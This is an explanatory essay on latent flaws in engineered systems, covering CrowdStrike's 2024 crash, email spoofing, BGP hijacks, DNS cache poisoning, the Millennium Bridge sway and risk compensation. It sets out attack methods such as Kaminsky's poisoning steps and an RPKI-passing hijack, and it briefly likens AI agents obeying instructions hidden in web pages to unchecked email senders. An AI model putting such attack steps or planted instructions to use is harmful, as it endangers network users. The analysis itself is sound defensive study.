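On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch the company had introduced in February. The definition of a new type of detection rule listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20.

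The 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, in all the test rules and in the first rules sent to customers, so the software never looked for the missing input and the flaw stayed hidden. The July update included a rule with a specific value in that field. When the software tried to compare this value with the missing input, it read beyond the end of its list. Because it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole machine crashed. CrowdStrike had checked the new rules with a validation program, but that program was also written as if there would be 21 inputs.

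CrowdStrike's decision to use the 21st field triggered this failure. The same rule would have crashed customers' machines even if the company had had only one customer, so scale determined only how much damage followed.

Suppose 1,000 machines each fail on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, about one fails per day, and the chance of losing all of them on the same day is negligible. If they are identical and always receive the same input, they all work for 999 days and then all fail on the thousandth. Any one machine's record looks the same in both cases, as it does with safeguards that share a cause. The same is true of any product with many identical copies, including an AI model with many users. An identical spare doesn't help because it fails on the same input, as the standby unit on Ariane 5 did.

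One remedy is to send an update to a few machines first. CrowdStrike did not do this with its July update, but has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive new rules. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Staged releases can weaken security, because machines still waiting for an update may lack protection against a new attack. Cloudflare says this is why it refreshes its features file every few minutes and sends it to its entire network. During the November 2025 outage, that practice spread the faulty file to every machine. But a file that crashes machines does so almost at once, so even a short pause after updating the first few machines would catch this kind of fault with little delay.

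Another remedy is to make the copies differ. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the faulty file affected both. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so it wrongly blocked people only on sites whose owners had set rules against bots. This variety limited the damage, although it was a by-product of the migration.

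### The reply from high-reliability theory

Perrow's critics point out that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. From the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick studied such "high-reliability organisations", such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their staff look out for small anomalies and check one another's work. They follow a strict hierarchy in routine operations, but in an emergency the people with the most relevant knowledge take over, whatever their rank. If this account is right, an organisation can combine the centralised and decentralised control that Perrow thought incompatible.

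Comair, AWS, the Iberian grid and CrowdStrike cannot settle the dispute, because all four are cases of failure. Both theories are also hard to refute, because Perrow's supporters can argue that a safe system has not had its accident yet, and their opponents can argue that an organisation that had an accident was never highly reliable.

The cases suggest that skilled people can make a difference when they have enough time and a manageable task. AWS's engineers had no procedure for congestive collapse, but they worked out a remedy and restored all the leases about three hours after DynamoDB returned. Comair's staff also had time, but they had too many flights to schedule by hand. The Spanish operators had 22 seconds to act, and they had already followed an agreed protocol for stopping oscillations, whose success helped raise the voltage.

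*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both schools for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but reliable parts can still be dangerous together. In Spain, the systems for cutting off customers met their requirements, but the grid still collapsed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that high-reliability research is of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

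That goes too far, because a well-run organisation would have caught some of these flaws. High-reliability staff are supposed to notice anomalies such as plants with the wrong protection settings and conventional generators that miss their targets. But these plants belonged to many different companies, and regulators wrote the rules. On an aircraft carrier, one captain is in charge of everybody whose mistakes might combine. The crew also get constant practice at their most dangerous work, launching and landing aircraft, whereas the Iberian grid's operators had never faced a cascade of this kind.

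## Adversaries arrive in systems built on trust

An adversary looks for the conditions that make a system fail and gains from the failure, whereas nobody did either in the Iberian blackout. The risk therefore depends less on how often those conditions arise by chance than on whether someone can find them and how much that person would gain.

Suppose an attack succeeds 1 time in a million and pays $1,000 when it works. If each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent, a million attempts cost $100 and bring in $1,000 on average. If each costs a cent, a million attempts cost $10,000, and nobody will bother. The flaw is the same in both cases, so the trigger can be a fall in the cost of trying, as when AI tools make it cheaper to search software for flaws, or a rise in what success pays.

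An attacker can also make rare failures coincide. Two independent checks seldom fail together by chance, but someone who knows a way past each can use both at once. (Staff who game a performance target are a different case, because they want the reward and not the failure.)

Email, routing and domain names depend on protocols (rules for exchanging messages between computers) that a small community of researchers and engineers wrote in the 1980s. Under each protocol, computers accepted certain information from unknown senders without checking it.

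### Email and the unchecked sender

Under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), published in 1981, the sending computer supplies the sender's address and the receiving computer accepts it without checking, so a forger can enter any address. According to TrustedSec's *Real or Fake?*, the designers assumed that every computer would give accurate sender information, and modern servers still accept mail sent under the 1981 rules. AI agents that follow instructions hidden in a web page have a similar weakness.

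Unwanted bulk email is older than SMTP. In 1978, a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement to several hundred users of ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. Spam became a business in the 1990s, when the public came online, and by the late 2000s it made up most of the world's email. Messages cost so little to send that one sale for every many thousands sent could pay for them. False sender addresses helped spammers avoid complaints and filters, and let fraudsters pose as a bank or an employer.

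Engineers have since added three checks, all of which use records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system:

| Check | What the receiving server verifies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The owner of the return address's domain has authorised the computer that delivered the message | Readers rarely see the return address, and forwarding can break the check |
| DKIM | A domain signed the message, and nobody has since altered the signed parts | The signing domain can differ from the one in the "From" line |
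| DMARC | The domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | The owner may ask servers to deliver failing messages anyway |

A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like a bank's can pass all three checks, because they verify the domain and not its owner's honesty.

Many owners have also adopted DMARC without enforcing it. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin) reports a July 2026 survey of the million most popular domains, of which 458,467 had a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of those records requested that servers quarantine or reject all failing mail, so about one in five of the million domains had real protection. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, requests no action and no reports. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to have a DMARC record in 2024, and many senders did no more than that. Less popular domains are further behind.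 DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap* cites a December 2025 count of 73.3 million domains, of which 14.9% had a record and 2.5% had one requesting that failing mail be rejected.

### Routing on other networks' word

The internet consists of roughly 88,000 networks. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) calls this "trust by default". When announcements overlap, routers choose the one for the smallest block. If one network announces 65,536 addresses and another announces 256 of them, traffic for those 256 goes to the second network, even if it doesn't own them.

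On 25 April 1997, an American provider with the network number AS 7007 accidentally diverted traffic from much of the internet. Bono (1997), writing for the provider in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, recounts that a customer sent its router about 23,000 routes, and that the company did not filter what it accepted from that customer. For reasons its engineers could not explain, the router split the routes into narrower blocks and erased the record of where they came from. It then passed on more than 73,000 routes that made AS 7007 look like the source of other networks' addresses. Staff unplugged all their equipment within 45 minutes, but Sprint, a larger network, could not clear the routes from its own routers, and some lingered elsewhere until about 7 p.m.

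AS 7007 is hard to classify because an honest mistake exposed the same gap that a thief would use. Bono doubted that he could have repeated the event on purpose. Nobody sought the failure, so the trigger was not an adversary and is better classed as scale and coupling. If each network makes such a mistake once in 10,000 years, 100 networks will produce one a century and 88,000 will produce about nine a year, and closer links between networks spread each mistake further. The flaw belongs to no class, since different triggers can expose it. The accident also showed the gap to anyone who might want to exploit it. Van Allen (1997), in *Wow, AS7007!*, wrote that day that it showed how "nearly anyone with a BGP router" could wreck the internet's routing tables.

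Eleven years later, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. According to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), Pakistan Telecom gave YouTube's addresses to its own machines so that its customers' requests went there instead. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs the rest from routing records. At 18:47 UTC on 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced to the outside world a block of 256 addresses inside the block of 1,024 that YouTube was announcing. Its provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on, and within two minutes the false route had spread as far as it would go.

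Pakistan Telecom had meant to block YouTube, but presumably only for its own customers. YouTube took 80 minutes to announce the same 256 addresses that Pakistan Telecom had announced. Routers then chose between the two routes by other rules, such as the shortest path, so some traffic still went to Pakistan. YouTube next announced the addresses as two blocks of 128, but few networks carried routes for blocks that small. The diversion ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the false route.

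In April 2018, hijackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's domain name service and gave a false address for MyEtherWallet, a website where people managed cryptocurrency, as Kentik's *BGP Hijacking* explains. Visitors who clicked past a warning that the site's security certificate was invalid reached a server in Russia that emptied their wallets, according to Internet Society's *Another BGP Hijacking Event Highlights the Importance of MANRS and Routing Security*. ThousandEyes points out that no authority can reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer. Cryptocurrency thus made a decades-old security gap more profitable to exploit. In August 2022, another hijacker stole about $235,000 from users of the currency exchange service Celer Bridge, as APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022) reports.

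#### What a signed route proves

The main fix is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce the block and the smallest part of it that the network may announce separately. Other networks can then reject announcements that don't match. Signed statements covered 67.43% of routes on 29 June 2026, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*.

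This check, if widely used, would have stopped most of the damage in 1997 and 2008, because the wrong network appeared as the source of the addresses. But a deliberate attacker can name the right network as the source. RPKI proves only that the named network is allowed to announce the block, not that it sent the announcement or that the rest of the path is real.

Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* describes how an attacker used this gap against the German hosting company Hetzner in August 2026. A false route for 256 of Hetzner's addresses entered the internet through a Romanian hosting network, with Hetzner's own network number listed as the source. Nobody has established who sent it. Hetzner's signed statement covered a block of 65,536 addresses and allowed announcements of blocks as small as 256, so every network that checked the false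 route found it valid.

The addresses belonged to servers that distributed updates for Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual machines. Within 33 minutes, the attacker had a genuine certificate for the site, so there was no warning like the one MyEtherWallet's users saw. The issuer, Let's Encrypt, tests whether an applicant controls a website by contacting the site from five places on the internet. The false route could divert traffic from most of those places at once, which made this a common-cause failure. Virtualizor's update program did not check signatures on the packages it downloaded, so it installed the attacker's software. The number of victims is unknown, but one hosting provider found changes on 5 of its 34 machines.

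Hetzner stopped the diversion after about twelve hours by announcing the same 256 addresses itself, then withdrew that announcement later in the day. The attacker's route returned five and a half hours after the withdrawal. A quiet period is much weaker evidence of safety when the threat is an adversary, who, unlike a storm, can return because a defence has been removed.

A newer kind of record, ASPA, lists the providers a network uses and would have exposed the false path. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of networks had published one early in the year, and by September 2026 the share had risen to 2.89%. ASPA would not stop every impostor, however. LACNIC, the Latin American address registry, describes an attacker who used forged identity documents to persuade a multinational provider to connect them under another network's number.

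### Domain names and Kaminsky's shortcut

To find a website's address, a computer usually queries a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users. The resolver queries the server responsible for the domain and stores the answer for a set time. Each query carries a 16-bit identifier, which the answer must repeat. The 65,536 possible identifiers are plenty for matching answers to queries but few enough for an attacker to guess. The resolver accepts the first matching answer, so a forger has to guess the identifier before the real answer arrives, typically within a tenth of a second.

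*Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) considers an attacker who sends 7,000 forged answers a second. That allows 700 guesses at the query's identifier in each race against the real answer, or about a 1.1% chance of winning. The attacker would need 65 races for an even chance of winning at least once. But an attacker who lost a race used to have to wait, because the resolver stored the real answer and stopped asking. If it kept answers for a day, 65 races would take 65 days. Storing answers was meant to save traffic, but it also masked the weakness of the short identifier.

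In 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) recounts that he was looking for a better way to stream video at the time. Edge (2008), in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*, explains the method:

1. The attacker makes the resolver look up a name that probably doesn't exist, such as foo1.example.net. It has no stored answer, so it must ask.
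2. The attacker floods it with forged answers carrying different identifiers. Each one refers the resolver to a server for example.net and supplies a false address for that server.
3. If none matches in time, the attacker immediately tries foo2.example.net, then foo3, and so on.
4. Once a forged answer matches, the resolver sends every later question about example.net to the attacker's server.

At ten races a second, 65 races take 6.5 seconds. Kaminsky's own tests took less than ten.

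Only the shortcut went undetected for around 25 years, though Edge says this of the whole flaw. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), the official warning, lists the short identifier among problems that were already public. Bellovin (2008), replying to the announcement on a network operators' mailing list, quoted a 1995 paper in which the DNS engineer Paul Vixie wrote that "it's just too easy to try them all". Ordinary use would never have revealed the danger, since honest servers don't send thousands of forged answers, so q in the earlier model was practically zero until someone chose to make it large.

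The emergency repair made resolvers vary a second number, the port from which they send each question. Many had used one port for everything. A resolver can choose from about 64,000 ports, so a forger now faces 64,000 × 65,536, or about 4.2 billion, combinations. A forger sending 7,000 answers a second needs about 116 hours for an even chance of success, up from seven seconds before the repair. On a fast local network, one programmer deceived a repaired server in under ten hours. CERT warned that some routers and firewalls rewrite the port numbers predictably, which undoes the repair.

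DNSSEC, the lasting repair, adds digital signatures to the answers. A resolver checks each signature against the domain's public key. The parent domain authenticates that key, and the same check repeats at each level up to the root of the system. A forger without the private key gains nothing by sending more guesses. The signatures show that an answer is authentic and unaltered, but they do not hide it from eavesdroppers.

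DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain's owner signs its records and the resolver checks the signatures. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts checking at 36% and properly linked signing at 7% in 2025. If the two were independent and people looked up all domains equally often, DNSSEC would protect about 2.5% of lookups. This is a rough estimate because real traffic favours popular domains. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* reports that 10.36% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains.

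### Why repairs take decades

The same multiplication explains much of the delay. If 10% of owners sign and 10% of networks check, only 1% of cases are protected. The first owner to sign and the first network to check both bear the costs immediately, but the owner gains nothing until networks check, and the network has nothing to check against until owners sign.

Checking is also riskier than signing, because a network that rejects bad routes may reject good ones too. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) finds that operators therefore tend to sign first and put off filtering. Filtering had reached only a little over 22% in Indonesia, but 65% in Myanmar. With DNSSEC, a mistake in the keys can make a domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. Automation would reduce such mistakes, but the domains under .com, 42% of the world's total, can't use it without approval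 from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names.

The need for compatibility also slows adoption of the new checks. A mail server that refused every message without them would lose genuine mail from old systems, so most servers still accept such messages, and owners of old systems have little reason to upgrade. A commenter on Berezin's article, who runs mail servers for his family, feared that a stricter DMARC policy would make his delivery problems worse.

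Random ports avoided most of these problems. Anyone who installed the 2008 update on their resolver benefited immediately, even if nobody else installed it, and the servers at the other end needed no change. Large organisations can also move quickly when they choose to. Kentik reports that China, long the biggest holdout from RPKI, signed the vast majority of its routes within weeks. This suggests that weak incentives, rather than technical difficulty, cause much of the delay in signing.

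### Was openness a mistake?

TrustedSec argues that trusting every sender made sense in 1981, before the modern internet existed. The network linked a few hundred computers, and authenticating senders would have required somebody to issue and revoke credentials for each one. Anyone who followed the rules could join, which probably helped the protocols spread. Nobody can say how much, because we see only the protocols that succeeded, and a more guarded design might have spread too.

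This is a good reason to let anyone join, but a weaker reason to leave out checks that add little overhead. A 32-bit identifier in DNS would have added two bytes to each message and excluded nobody. It would have made guessing 65,536 times harder, which is about as much protection as random ports provided in 2008. The designers had little reason to consider this because they needed the identifier only to match answers to questions.

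The defence is weaker still for the 1990s. Vixie had described the guessing attack in print by 1995, and the AS 7007 accident showed in 1997 that routing on trust was dangerous even among honest operators. Operators could filter their customers' routes without a new protocol or worldwide agreement. Bono's company was filtering all its neighbours' routes by the day after the accident. In 2026, the provider that first accepted the false Hetzner route either had no such filter on its customer or had one that failed.

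## Users respond to the system and change its load

In use feedback, people expose a flaw by adapting to the system, without meaning to cause a failure. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler, Texas, did this by typing faster with practice.

Some feedback amplifies a disturbance. If traffic on a motorway slows slightly and each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front, cars further back come to a standstill. Other feedback offsets a benefit, because people who feel safer take more risks. Suppose new brakes would cut crashes by 20% if everyone drove as before. If drivers then take risks that raise crashes by 10%, the result is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, and a 12% benefit remains. If the extra risks raise crashes by 25%, nothing remains. (Staff who game a performance target also produce use feedback, as do people whose approval developers use to train an AI model.)

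### The Millennium Bridge, June 2000

The Millennium Bridge is a 333 m footbridge across the Thames in London, with unusually flat suspension cables. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, describes its opening on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed that day, with as many as 2,000 on the bridge at once. When the crowd was large, the deck swayed from side to side, by up to about 70 mm on the centre span. Many people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The sway died down whenever the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The bridge closed on 12 June for more than 20 months.

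The designers had allowed for sideways forces from walkers, but not for how those forces change when the deck moves. Others had seen the effect before. A 1972 report described a German footbridge that swayed under 300 to 400 people at its opening, and film from 1975 shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge, swaying under a crowd of demonstrators. Japanese researchers published a study of a swaying footbridge in 1993. Few practising engineers knew of these cases, and the British design code did not cover the problem.

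A person walking at two steps a second pushes the ground once to the left and once to the right each second. On a firm floor, the sideways pushes of a crowd mostly cancel out. On a deck that is swaying slightly, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and on average the adjusted pushes go in the direction the deck is moving. These pushes make the deck sway further, which makes people adjust their steps more.

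Arup measured this by having crowds walk on the closed bridge. The average sideways force per person turned out to be proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck:

F = k × V

*Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, a design guide by the Arup engineers Low and Burnton, puts k at 300 newton-seconds per metre. If the deck moves at 0.1 m per second, each person therefore pushes it along with 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3 kg bag. Damping, the friction inside a structure, also produces a force roughly proportional to velocity, but it opposes the motion. Walkers thus act as negative dampers, each cancelling a little of the bridge's own damping.

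### The critical number of walkers

When the walkers cancel all the damping, any small sway grows. Arup's formula for the number at which this happens comes from Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*. In Low and Burnton's version it is:

N = 4πcfM / (μk)

Here c is the damping ratio, the bridge's damping as a fraction of the smallest amount that would stop it from swinging back and forth. The frequency of the sway is f, and M is the effective mass that takes part in it. The top line is the bridge's own damping. The bottom line is the negative damping that one average walker contributes, where μ allows for people near the ends of a span moving less than those in the middle. For a span that swings in a simple curve with walkers spread evenly along it, μ is 0.5.

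The formula does not include the size of the sway, because doubling the sway quadruples both the energy that walkers put in and the energy that damping removes, so their ratio stays the same. A crowd larger than N therefore makes even a very small sway grow.

Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, give values for the north span before its repair: a damping ratio of 0.0075, a frequency of 1.03 Hz and a mass of 113,000 kg. With k at 300, the formula gives

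N = 4π × 0.0075 × 1.03 × 113,000 / (0.5 × 300) ≈ 73.

In December 2000, Arup tested the north span by adding walkers in stages. Newland reports in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the sway grew only slightly until 166 people were walking, then increased so violently that the engineers stopped the test. The span can hold perhaps 700 people, so the opening-day crowd could easily have exceeded the critical number.

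The difference between 73 and 166 is large. Low and Burnton report that instability did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the limit, as if walking stayed random until something such as wind set the deck moving. Strogatz and colleagues add that the sway grows so slowly near the threshold that a stepwise test overshoots the limit. This slow growth probably accounts for only part of the difference. If the limit had been 73, a crowd of 100 would have nearly tripled the sway every 55 seconds, and the test ran for over 20 minutes.

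The inputs are also uncertain. Arup's formula would give 166 walkers with either a k of about 130 or a damping ratio of 0.017. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) uses a damping value for the same span that is more than twice that of Strogatz and colleagues, and putting it into the formula gives 195. Arup reported that its formula predicted the number in its tests, so it presumably used different inputs from those published with the later models. The formula correctly shows that more damping or more mass allows more walkers, but the accuracy of its answer depends on the damping figure, which Low and Burnton warn that designers seldom know with confidence.

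### The repair

Arup considered stiffening the bridge to raise all its sway frequencies above about 1.3 Hz, the highest that normal walking was thought to excite. The centre span's lowest sway frequency was 0.49 Hz. Tripling a frequency takes nine times the stiffness, and more when the stiffening steel adds weight. The extra structure would have spoiled the thin, blade-like look the architects wanted.

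The engineers added damping instead. They fitted 37 viscous dampers, mostly beneath the deck, which turn movement into heat by forcing fluid through a narrow gap. They also fitted more than 50 tuned mass dampers, weights of one to three tonnes that swing against the motion of the deck. Most of the tuned mass dampers guard against vertical bouncing, although the engineers had no reason from the tests to expect it.

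Arup designed the repair for two people per square metre, compared with a peak of 1.3 to 1.5 on opening day. It calculated that the centre span would need a damping ratio above 20%, up from an original ratio that was typically 1% or less. If the deck is 4 m wide, the 144 m span holds about 1,150 people at the design density. The bridge weighs two tonnes per metre, and about half the span's weight, 144 tonnes, takes part in the sway. With these values and N set to 1,150, the formula gives a required damping ratio of roughly 19%, close to Arup's figure.

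On 30 January 2002, 2,000 people walked across the repaired bridge three times at different speeds. Its movements were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits, and it reopened the next month.

### Did the walkers fall into step?

Arup called the effect "synchronous lateral excitation" because its engineers believed that people found it more comfortable to walk in time with the sway. Strogatz and colleagues built a mathematical model of this, based on work on fireflies that flash in unison. Each walker has a natural pace, and the swaying deck shifts the timing of their steps. Those whose pace is close to the bridge's frequency fall into step with the sway and amplify it, while the rest drift in and out of time and add no energy on average. According to Strogatz and colleagues, steps stay scattered until the crowd reaches a critical size, when swaying and synchrony emerge together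 and strengthen each other.

The model by Strogatz and colleagues reproduces the crowd test well, but they used that same test to estimate one of its main quantities, how strongly a sway shifts a walker's timing, so the match on crowd size is no evidence for the model. A better sign is that it also predicts a typical sway of about 20 mm, close to what the engineers recorded just before they stopped. Strogatz's team calls its equation for the walkers "much more tentative" than the one for the bridge.

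Belykh and colleagues argue that the swaying started first and caused the synchrony. If two people put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing the deck to the left and the other equally hard to the right, their pushes cancel. If the deck then moves a little to the left while their feet are down, the leg pushing left becomes more slanted and pushes harder sideways, while the leg pushing right becomes more upright and pushes less. The net push is now to the left, the way the deck is already moving, even though neither person has changed the timing of a step.

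Simulations tested the idea with three kinds of walker. The first kind could not change the timing of their steps, yet the bridge still became unstable at about the predicted number of walkers. The third kind synchronised easily, but the bridge began to sway before they did.

Observations from other bridges also favour this account. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 that have swayed under crowds, with little sign of people walking in step. On the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, researchers estimated from video that at most 20% of walkers were synchronised. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed at two frequencies at once, neither of which matched the average walking pace. The centre span of the Millennium Bridge swayed at 0.49 Hz, so people would have had to take about one step per second, half the normal rate, to keep time with it. Opening-day footage shows people rocking together,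 but their heads and shoulders are easier to see than their feet.

The crowd test can't settle the question, because Arup had told the walkers to keep the pace that matched the bridge's sway. In the simulations, whether a walker increases or reduces the sway depends on the rule for placing the next foot, and the rule that increases it has only limited laboratory evidence. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) notes that people on the bridge kept falling into and out of step with it, which fits either theory. Allan McRobie, a Cambridge engineer, co-wrote both the 2005 and the 2021 papers, but the older explanation remains common. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* (2025) still attributes the swaying to people locking into step.

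Belykh and colleagues explain more convincingly how the swaying starts, though synchrony may well make it worse afterwards. If the swaying depended on people falling into step, a new bridge with a frequency of 0.4 Hz would be safe, since hardly anyone walks that slowly, but if negative damping is enough, that bridge needs dampers like any other. On either theory the load comes from people responding to the deck, so the swaying is a case of use feedback.

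### Why a small test crowd would not have revealed the flaw

If engineers had tested the north span before the opening by sending 50 people across it, those people would have cancelled 30% of the damping, since the critical number was 166. The remaining 70% would still have stopped any sway, so the bridge would have looked steady, as it would have with 150 people. Repeating the test would not have revealed the problem. Arup's engineers warn that a bridge's good record under lighter loads does not show how it will behave at the critical number.

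The engineers could have found the flaw with a small crowd if they had measured damping instead of movement. According to Newland, net damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers. It would have dropped from 0.75% with no one walking to about 0.52% with 50 people and 0.30% with 100, and a straight line through those points reaches zero at 166. Damping is difficult to measure while people are walking, and before June 2000 the designers had no reason to try.

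The bridge could also belong in the scale and coupling class, since nothing happened until the crowd was large enough. But the size of the crowd mattered because of how each person responded to the bridge's movement. If walkers had kept pushing as they do on firm ground, their pushes would have largely cancelled out, even with 2,000 of them.

### Risk compensation

People may drive faster in a safer car. Economists and psychologists call this risk compensation, and it is the best-studied example of feedback that offsets a benefit. The latent flaw is the assumption in a forecast or safety rule that people will behave as before.

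The American economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim about such responses in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the mid-1960s, the US government had required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns and other protection. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from the years before the rules and used it to predict later death rates without them. Actual rates were about as high as predicted, so he concluded that drivers had offset virtually the whole benefit. His figures over time suggested that fewer people in cars had died but more pedestrians had, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks. His comparison between states did not show this shift.

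Peltzman inferred the drivers' response from the gap between two estimates, without observing anyone driving, so an error in either estimate would look like a change in behaviour. In 1984, John Graham and Steven Garber showed that his result depended heavily on the mathematical form of his model, and that another reasonable form implied the rules had saved many lives. That same year, Robert Crandall and Graham found signs in newer data that drivers were compensating, but not enough to cancel the devices' direct benefit.

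The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), where he proposed that each person has a target level of risk, as a thermostat has a target temperature. People who perceive less risk than their target take more risks until they are back at it. Peltzman's reasoning allows for a partial offset, because a driver who gains safety may give up only some of it by driving faster. Wilde's theory implies that a safety device has no lasting effect on accidents per head unless it also changes the target.

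That is hard to reconcile with the long-term record. US road deaths fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1972 to about 10 in 2014, although Americans drove much more. A supporter can reply that the target must have fallen by more than half, but that reply would fit any outcome unless the target can be measured independently.

#### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

The strongest evidence for compensation comes from a taxi company in Munich in the 1980s. Some of its cabs had anti-lock brakes, which let the driver steer while braking hard by keeping the wheels from locking, and the rest were otherwise the same. Researchers followed the fleet for three years, during which the cabs had 747 accidents (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994, *Improved Safety through Technical Measures?*). The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant,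 and their accidents were no less severe.

Observers posing as passengers took 113 trips over a fixed route without knowing which brakes each cab had. They recorded sharper turns, poorer lane-keeping and more near-conflicts with other traffic in the cabs with anti-lock brakes. Hidden instruments in 20 of the cabs showed that their drivers braked hard more often.

This is a good design, since the two groups worked for the same firm on the same streets and did not know anyone was watching. But even if the 747 accidents had split evenly between equal groups, chance alone could have moved the ratio by about 14% either way, so the study rules out a large benefit but not one of 5 or 10%. Taxi drivers are also unusual because they drive all day, so they learn exactly what their brakes can do, and because they earn more if they finish each trip sooner.

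Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang later studied ordinary drivers for the US road safety agency in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009). Anti-lock brakes reduced crashes overall by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fewer pedestrians died, but more cars ran off the road. Riskier driving might explain the cars running off the road, but so might drivers swerving in an emergency and steering off the road, which they could do because the wheels no longer locked.

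#### Seat belts

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav looked for the same response to seat belts in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They used data from all 50 US states and Washington, D.C., for 1983 to 1997, when states were passing belt laws at different times. To estimate the effect of belt use on deaths, they relied on the changes in use that the laws caused. People may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, so a direct comparison of belt use and deaths would be misleading. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for laws that police could enforce only after stopping a driver for something else.

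Higher belt use reduced deaths among people in cars. If belted drivers had become careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. Belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated. Drivers may have become slightly more careless, by too little to detect, or reckless drivers may have been the last to obey the law.

#### How large the effect is

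In *Risky Business* (2000), a review of the research, James Hedlund suggested that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, they can gain by changing their behaviour and they are free to do so. This fits the difference between brakes and belts. A Munich taxi driver could feel the new brakes at every hard stop and use them to save time. A driver feels no effect from a belt until there is a crash, and it does not make trips faster.

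Later reviews have found little risk compensation among people who use protective equipment. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. Many of these studies compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who did not, and cautious people may be more likely to choose them, which could hide some compensation. Trials avoid this problem by assigning people to use the equipment. *Is Risk Compensation Threatening Public Health in the Covid-19 Pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) cites six trials of face masks, covering more than 2,000 households, that also measured hand-washing. People assigned to wear masks did not wash their hands less in any of the six.

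How much users' behavior offsets the benefit of a safety measure depends on the measure. For belts, helmets and masks, any offset is too small to detect reliably. Street lighting falls in between. Norwegian researchers found that drivers went faster and paid less attention on newly lit roads, but lighting still reduces accidents overall. Anti-lock brakes are the clearest case of a large offset, though they still prevent some crashes. Peltzman's complete offset therefore looks like an extreme, and Wilde's theory looks mistaken. Even so, a test track with hired drivers will overstate the benefit of any device that lets people finish sooner. Measuring that offset takes a trial like Munich's, with ordinary users who have had months to learn what the device allows them to do.

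## High stakes attached to a measure

A proxy measure is a number that stands in for a quality people care about, as a test score stands in for what a pupil has learned. It can track that quality well for years while nobody gains much from raising the number. The latent flaw is that people can raise the number without improving the quality, and they start to do so once jobs, money or status depend on it.

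### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, proposed that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Suppose a government notices that inflation tends to follow the growth of bank deposits, so it restricts deposits. Banks may then find ways to lend that don't count as deposits, so that inflation no longer follows deposit growth.

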